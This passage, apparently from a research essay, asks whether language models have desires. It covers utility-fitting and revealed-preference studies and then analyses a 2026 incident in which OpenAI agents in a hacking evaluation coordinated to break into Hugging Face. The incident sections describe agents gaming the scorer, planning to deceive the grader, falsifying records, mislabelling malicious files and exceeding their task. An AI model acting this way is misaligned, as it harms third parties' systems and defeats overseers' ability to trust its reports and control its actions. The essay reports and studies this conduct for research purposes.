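This is close to the observed 70%, but many other values would fit a single pair equally well, so the test is whether the same values also predict the model's choices on other pairs. If $10 has a μ of −0.7 and a σ of 0.6, the model should take the kayak over the money 84% of the time and the horse over the money 96% of the time. If it instead usually took the money over the horse, no set of utilities could fit all three pairs.

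Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted a model's choices better when the model was more capable. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, such as preferring the horse to the kayak, the kayak to the money and the money to the horse. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The utilities also predicted some answers that the models gave in their own words. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

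Larger models also seemed to value some outcomes as means to others. Their utilities fitted this pattern when hard work made a promotion more likely, but not when the researchers used unrealistic odds in which hard work made a promotion less likely. This is closer to wanting, in Stalnaker's sense, than a bare ranking is, because it connects what the model prefers with what the model takes to be true.

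The researchers also trained probes to predict the utilities from the models' activations, and in larger models the probes did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This result doesn't show whether the models use this information to choose. The steering experiments by Gilg and colleagues answered that question only for choices between tasks.

### When a model can say "no preference"

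Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They got such figures by fitting the curve a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country.

This method can make a slight preference look strong. Suppose the utility of N lives is 0.2 ln(N) for one country and 0.2 ln(N) + 0.46 for another. One life in the second country then has the same utility as ten in the first, because 0.2 ln(10) is 0.46. But if the square root in the choice formula is 1, the model would choose the second country only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

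In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a rating scale. The model again ranked some countries above others when every point on the scale favoured one country or the other, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison when they added that as a middle option.

The neutral answer doesn't prove that the model has no leaning. Developers presumably want a chatbot to say that all lives are equal, and a forced choice might expose a bias that this answer hides. But a leaning that disappears whenever the model is allowed to decline poorly predicts what it will do when it isn't forced to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" in moral dilemmas, excludes those answers from the ranking and reports separately how common they are.

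Khan and colleagues found similar problems with opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a hiring exercise, models rated some cover letters very differently when they had to give reasons first.

Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, got very similar utilities from GPT-4o in seven languages, with typing errors, and with different wordings and labels. Both results can be right, because these checks always offered a choice between two options, and Khan's group changed that format. Two rankings can also correlate strongly even if many close pairs switch places, since the asteroid will rank below the kayak under almost any wording.

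Another problem is that answers can depend on the order of the options. On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whatever the options were. A model that always answered "A" would pick the horse in ten of the 20 answers, and the formula would record indifference. Mazeika and colleagues think such answers do express indifference, and averaging over both orders did make the utilities better at predicting new choices. But after averaging, a mere habit of picking the first option would also look like indifference.

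### Choosing a task and then having to do it

These models chose between hypothetical outcomes, such as receiving a kayak. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which people show through choices that have real consequences for them. The two often differ. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose a task and then do it.

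In one experiment, a model chose between a list of items and a list twice as long. Some lists were tedious, such as temperatures to convert or words to alphabetize, while others called for metaphors or crossword clues. With output length held equal, models usually chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues argue that companies had no reason to train this preference, since many users want help with tedious work.

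But the tedious tasks also had right answers, unlike the creative ones. A model whose training rewarded correct answers might choose the shorter list because it offers fewer chances to make a mistake. Testing the model on dull work that is hard to get wrong, such as copying one line many times, would help separate the two explanations.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Such questions scored 310 Elo points lower than otherwise similar ones, so a model would choose one over a similar question only about 14% of the time. Position also affected the choice. If two questions were equally attractive, six of the 20 models would have picked the one in their favoured position about three-quarters of the time or more.

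Wang and colleagues also let the models write on any topic. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common topics were memory and attention. The researchers then created questions that called for such writing, and nearly every model preferred them to every kind of question real people had asked. The researchers call this a preference for "leisure". It might also be a performance, because an invitation to write about anything is still a prompt, and the models may write about memory because they predict that an AI with free time would.

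### Rewards that make no difference

People who want something will usually work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same. They first had seven models choose between policies, or between saving lives in different countries, religions and animal species. Utilities fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back.

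The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome had been offered for each.

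| Versions of the prompt | How often the judges preferred the entry from the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward, against low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The high-ranked reward made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The models also wrote no better for a high-ranked reward than for no reward at all, which counts against the explanation that both rewards were worth having because most of them involved saving lives. The models wrote worse when the sponsor supported a harmful cause, so even if they doubted that the sponsor existed, they weren't simply ignoring it. A direct appeal improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. The simplest conclusion is that these models expressed consistent preferences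 in a questionnaire, but those preferences did not motivate them elsewhere. On Stalnaker's definition, that is a good reason not to call the preferences desires.

The priorities a model states can also differ from those its decisions imply. Suppose a model says that missing a disease is ten times as bad as treating a healthy person. It should then treat anyone whose probability of having the disease is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it treats only people above 1 in 3, its decisions imply that a missed case is only twice as bad. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that models often misstate such ratios. Adding an explicit probability to the prompt substantially changed the ratios implied by their decisions, so even revealed preferences depend on how researchers present the case.

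### One desire or many

An interpretationist would look for the wants that make the best sense of all this behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes a 2025 summary of this view by Goldstein and Lederman, who judge such wants by how well they predict what the system does, assuming that it is rational. Candidates include wanting to help the user and wanting to please the user.

The philosopher Keith Frankish proposes a much narrower one. He adopts Dennett's account in *What are large language models doing?* (2024) because it is generous to models. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and inferred that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day and that a fan who wanted to see the place should go there. Frankish grants that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and that we could ascribe millions of other beliefs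 to it in the same way.

Frankish grants a language model only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. Frankish argues that informing or comforting people would meet no need of the model's, so Dennett's method gives no reason to ascribe desires to do so. We can predict a chess computer by assuming that it wants to play chess, without adding that it enjoys the competition. He concludes that models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" ("conative" means related to wanting). On his view, training with human feedback makes a model better at the game but gives it no new aims.

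Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this view well. An appeal to do well is in effect an instruction about how to play, while the sponsor's spending has no bearing on the game. The task choices are harder to explain this way, because converting 20 temperatures and converting 40 are equally good moves. Frankish could call the choice of the shorter list a quirk of play, like the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early. But Dennett accepted that the program thought it should do that. By the same standard, a quirk that helps predict new choices could count as a want.

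Frankish ascribes more desires to people than to language models because what people say is connected with much else that they do. This difference has narrowed since 2024 because models can now use tools. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time with a computer, GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns. A desire to play the chat game does not predict either activity.

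Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, since a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest in reply that each session might be a separate agent with its own desires, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce the varied behaviour.

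The models answered each forced-choice question separately, but their answers were still consistent with each other. If separate agents gave those answers, they would need to share many preferences. A goal of pleasing the user could explain why GPT-4o called all lives equal when it had that option, and why models avoided unwelcome truths. It doesn't obviously explain why they preferred contemplative questions to the ones people actually ask.

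### Three causes of the same choice

Wants are harder to identify than beliefs, partly because a want can't be correct or incorrect. Researchers can test a supposed belief by checking whether it is accurate and whether it changes with the evidence. When a model's choices suggest a strange preference, they can't check it for accuracy, so the result may reflect either a strange want or a bad measurement.

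The same choice can have different causes. Suppose a model chooses to write crossword clues instead of converting temperatures. Training may have made "crossword" a likely answer to questions of this kind, without giving the model a goal that the choice serves. The model may be following an instruction, or predicting what the user would like it to choose. Or it may have a goal of its own that writing the clues would serve.

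To distinguish a habit from a goal, researchers could describe the task without the word "crossword" or, as in the proposed test of the preference vector, offer the crossword clues only after some dull work, such as temperature conversions. A habit tied to the word should weaken under the new description. A model with a goal should accept some conversions to reach the clues, and researchers could raise the number until it refuses. If it would do about 20 conversions for the clues but only five for a metaphor, it should also sort more words for the clues than for the metaphor. This would be a fairer test than using the sponsor's rewards, because the model would get what it chose.

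It is harder to rule out that the preference vector represents what the prompt calls for rather than what the model, or its current persona, favours. When Gilg and colleagues added statements such as "you adore cheese" to a prompt, the models' choices shifted, and so did the vector's scores for tasks about cheese. The researchers reply that steering can make a model choose a task that its persona prompt opposes. That evidence is limited, because strengthening a signal that represented "the prompt calls for this task" could have the same effect.

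A sharper test would tell the model that it adores cheese but instruct it to choose the task without cheese. If the model complied and the vector still scored the cheese task higher, the vector would be tracking something closer to liking than to obedience.

### Whether training shapes the want or only the act

A preference for avoiding unwelcome truths is useful for comparing the three readings. Someone might say that a model with this preference doesn't want to upset people.

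On the predictive reading, this is a good ascription if it also predicts what the model does in other situations. It should predict, for instance, that the model will soften its criticism of a poem and put off bad news. It also has to predict the model's behavior better than rival ascriptions do. Wang and colleagues found that models preferred questions from users who sounded distressed, which counts against saying that the models want to avoid upset people.

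On the training-history reading, the remark means that graders gave unwelcome replies poor grades, and the data on sycophancy contain evidence that they did. But during training a model usually has to answer whatever question it receives, so graders are unlikely to have rewarded choosing an easier one. A follower of Skinner would have to say that this choice belongs to a more general type of behaviour that graders did reward. Dennett raised the same difficulty about the man who hands over his wallet. Wang and colleagues also had no base models for comparison, so they could not tell which preferences were already present after pre-training.

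On the inner-cause reading, some state in the model must represent the user's likely displeasure and help cause the choice. Researchers could look for a state that is active when the honest answer is unwelcome, suppress it, and see whether the model stops avoiding such questions. If the model still avoided them, something else would be the cause, perhaps the kinds of topic that tend to have unwelcome answers.

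The model could earn the same rewards through a wish to please people, a wish to avoid arguments, or many separate habits, as could the model rewarded for agreeing about a poem. Knowing the rewards narrows down what the model might want but doesn't settle it.

An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether training has changed what a model wants. They used example answers instead of rewards to train a small Llama model to choose between options A and B as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers describe this as rewriting the model's utilities, but the model could have learned only how to answer questions of that form.

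Its open-ended answers offer some evidence. They named the option with the highest utility 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards, so they still followed the model's utilities to nearly the same extent. But the model had already agreed with the assembly on most comparisons, so many of those answers would have fitted the old utilities as well as the new ones. A better test would use only questions on which the two sets of utilities rank different answers highest. If the model then followed the new utilities in its own words, and did some dull work to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly, the training would have changed more than its choice of letter.

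## Explaining the Hugging Face break-in by what the agents wanted

Researchers can study what a model wants by offering it more choices, but someone investigating an incident usually has only the records. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Some of its agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later judged that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

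### What METR had to go on

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote before acting. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

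OpenAI had cut off access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, even for its own researchers, so the investigators couldn't question it, examine its activations, or see what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, for most of the reading. METR warned that Sol made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

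### Why the scorer rather than the answers

Each task required an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The evaluation's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

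The agents kept going for days because of a false belief. They had read the paper describing the evaluation, and expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

This is the best evidence for METR's judgement. Agents that wanted only the correct flag would have stopped when they had it. The agents might still have wanted a worked solution to satisfy the grader they imagined, but many were already confident that their task had none.

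METR also had Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
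| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of these agents must have had both top reasons, so the counts barely distinguish the two. When Sol chose a main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels in detail and thought the two reasons were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might study earlier attempts to learn about the scorer.

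In July, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's findings, still called looking up solutions "a primary driver", but it also found that reasoning about the grader kept many agents working long after they had the flag. Both accounts could be right if the search for solutions helped start the attack and reasoning about the grader prolonged it.

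### What the claim about motive implies

"The agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked" summarises the behaviour of about 700 agents, and they didn't all behave alike. Some thought they had already failed because the correct flag appeared in their transcripts, but they still ran risky experiments to help the others. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and continued anyway, giving the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it", neither of which concerns the scorer. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it.

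The claim also implies that the agents would have stopped if they had learned the truth about the grader. An agent trying to pass would then have submitted its flag, and one trying to help others pass would have told them to submit theirs.

The records contain only weak evidence about this. One agent that had coordinated much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the others found no connection to the programs they had to attack, but its transcript ended soon afterwards. Many other agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, apparently because something shut them down, so the general decline in activity doesn't show that they had lost interest.

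On the predictive reading, the claim can be good even if nobody examines the model's activations. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who defines wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". By that definition the agents clearly had wants, but it is harder to say what they wanted.

The false belief about the grader helps explain why agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the correct flag for their own task. The advice would be strange from an agent that cared only about getting the right answer, but it makes sense if the agent expected a grader to search the transcript for the flag's first appearance. Someone who knew only that training had rewarded passing grades would not have predicted the warnings.

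Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, would prefer the drier style of a plane crash report. He agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went too far in describing agents as "giddy with excitement". Leaving out that phrase wouldn't make our predictions about the agents worse, but leaving out their belief about the grader would.

In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that such agents have no goals of their own, only sub-goals that are meaningless apart from the aims people set. He compares these sub-goals to a footballer's aim of running past a defender, which makes sense only as part of trying to score. But OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit a particular weakness, and they tried to get a passing grade without doing so, more like a footballer who bribes the referee. Cochrane could reply that people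 also created the grades, but the agents could have had the goal of passing regardless of where it came from.

### Three explanations and how to test them

One explanation is that training gave the model an inner goal of succeeding at tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* proposes a version in which the model wants to succeed at the task in front of it, to do the kinds of things that helped before, and to gain capabilities that would make it more successful in general.

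Another possible explanation is that training left the model with habits of cheating and probing its surroundings, without any goal that these habits serve. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* provides evidence of such training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. Out-of-bounds probing also became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

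A third explanation is that the agents were continuing a role. Their instructions described a hacking exercise, and the messages they found seemed to come from a team of hackers, so they may have carried on as members of that team would. Some called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". This explanation fits Shanahan's view of a language model as a simulator of characters.

To compare these explanations, researchers could give new agents an impossible task, the correct flag and the same messages from other agents. They could then tell one group that nobody would grade the task, show a second group how the grader really worked, and tell a third group that OpenAI had already recorded a permanent pass for every agent.

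| Explanation | No grading | True grader disclosed | Pass already recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of passing | Stop | Submit the flag and stop | Stop |
| Habits from graded training | Keep probing if the task resembles those in training | Probably submit the flag | Keep probing |
| Role in a team of hackers | Continue with the team | Continue with the team | Continue with the team |

Removing the grading would test METR's claim better than telling the agents the truth about the grader, because a habit fixed in the weights would continue without the reward that produced it. Telling them the truth would not distinguish a goal from a habit, since training also rewarded agents for submitting answers that passed.

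The results would still need careful interpretation. An agent might not believe that nobody was grading it, and an agent that wanted capabilities for their own sake might keep going in all three groups. Anyone defending the inner-goal explanation should therefore say in advance exactly what the goal is.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This fits a goal or habit of looking for other methods when stuck. It fits the role explanation less well, though agents with easier tasks may have finished before they found the messages.

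OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The role explanation predicts a large drop, but training may also have taught the model different habits for ordinary conversations, and the software may have limited what it could do.

One oddity favours the training explanation. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions to deceive the grader, but showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a grader with the full transcript could also have read. METR suggests that they may have learned in training not to worry about this, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what models write in their reasoning. The agents may instead have got this idea from the paper about the evaluation.

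### What Nim's signs meant

A year before the incident, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) against reading too much into the behaviour of AI systems. They were writing about "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They argued that research on scheming was repeating the faults of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

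In the most famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or made one sign for the water and another for the bird. To tell which, researchers would have needed to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had trained under Skinner, began a similar project with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, a pun on Noam Chomsky. He imagined taking Nim to Africa to interpret for wild chimpanzees. But when he studied videos of the lessons and analysed Nim's signs statistically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. One of Nim's utterances was sixteen signs long, but it began "Give orange me give eat orange me" and continued in the same way. Terrace suggested that Nim had learned only that making lots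 of signs brought food or tickling sooner.

Skinner could have given this explanation. It gives us reason to doubt that Nim used grammar, but not that he wanted the orange. If anything, wanting the orange helps to explain why he kept signing. Similarly, evidence that training rewarded the OpenAI agents for cheating would not by itself show that they didn't want to pass.

Summerfield and colleagues complained that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what they were testing, and used mental words that their results didn't justify. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They treated this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but a model that follows instructions would also be expected to do this.

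Some researchers might reply that a single anecdote is enough to show a dangerous behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues compare relying on one anecdote to judging a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call could be an honest mistake, so we need to see whether the player keeps doing it. They accept another objection, that AI systems improve quickly while chimpanzees don't, so a study that waits for every control condition could come too late to be useful. But they think researchers have put too much weight on speed.

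Some of these criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face incident. No researcher invented a story to tempt the agents, and METR could count what hundreds of them did. The agents also weren't simply following OpenAI's instructions, which had ruled out their approach. But they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks.

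Those messages may also have prompted the agents, much as Nim's trainers unconsciously prompted him. An agent that had just read many messages about the scorer might give the scorer as its own reason for joining, even if it would have joined anyway. Because the agents read the same messages, their explanations are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers could test this by giving new agents messages with a different reason for the attack. If the agents then repeated that reason and behaved the same way, we could learn little from their stated motives about why they joined.

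The lack of a clear theory also makes it hard to say whether the incident was scheming. Soon after OpenAI disclosed it, the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that he saw no sign of scheming or of an attempt to mislead users. METR later found that many agents had planned to deceive the automated grader, and that a few had given malicious files innocent descriptions. It found only rare and weak signs that agents had reasoned about how to avoid being detected by people. Whether this counts as scheming depends partly on whether scheming has to involve deceiving a human.

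### What written reasoning can show

A model's written reasoning doesn't always include what influenced its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which a hint often changed a model's answer, but the reasoning mentioned relying on the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. So if a motive doesn't appear in an agent's reasoning, that is weak evidence that the agent didn't have it.

A motive that does appear in an agent's written reasoning is better evidence, especially if it comes before the action and predicts its details. The reasoning is already in the agent's context when it chooses what to do next, so it can affect the choice, unlike the after-the-fact explanations that Skinner distrusted. But it might have no effect if whatever produced the reasoning would have produced the action anyway.

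An investigator could test whether an agent's stated reason guided its actions by editing its reasoning. Suppose an agent writes that Hugging Face may hold information about the scorer, and then searches for it. The investigator could replace that sentence with one about finding a worked solution and let the model continue. If it then searched for solutions, the stated reason was probably guiding it. If it still searched for information about the scorer, something else probably was. METR had access to Sol, so it could have run this test on a small share of the agents, but not on the model that mattered most.

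Messages to other agents are weaker evidence of motive than private reasoning, because the sender may be trying to persuade the recipient. For example, one agent urged another to go through with a risky experiment, arguing that the results would save hundreds of others. This shows what the sender thought would be persuasive, but not necessarily why it wanted the experiment. Even records of actions aren't completely reliable, since at least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

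Despite these problems, the transcripts can rule out some explanations. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, so a belief that OpenAI had authorised it can't be why they joined. The transcripts are also good evidence for METR's view of what most of the agents were looking for. They are much weaker evidence of why the agents kept looking, because an agent pursuing a goal, following a habit or playing a role could have written much the same reasoning.

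On the inner-cause reading, METR's claim would also require a state in the model that represented passing the grader as a goal and helped cause the attack. Researchers could look for such a state, weaken it with steering, and see whether new agents given the same messages still joined the attack. OpenAI encrypted the model instead of deleting it, so the experiment is still possible, but only with OpenAI's permission.
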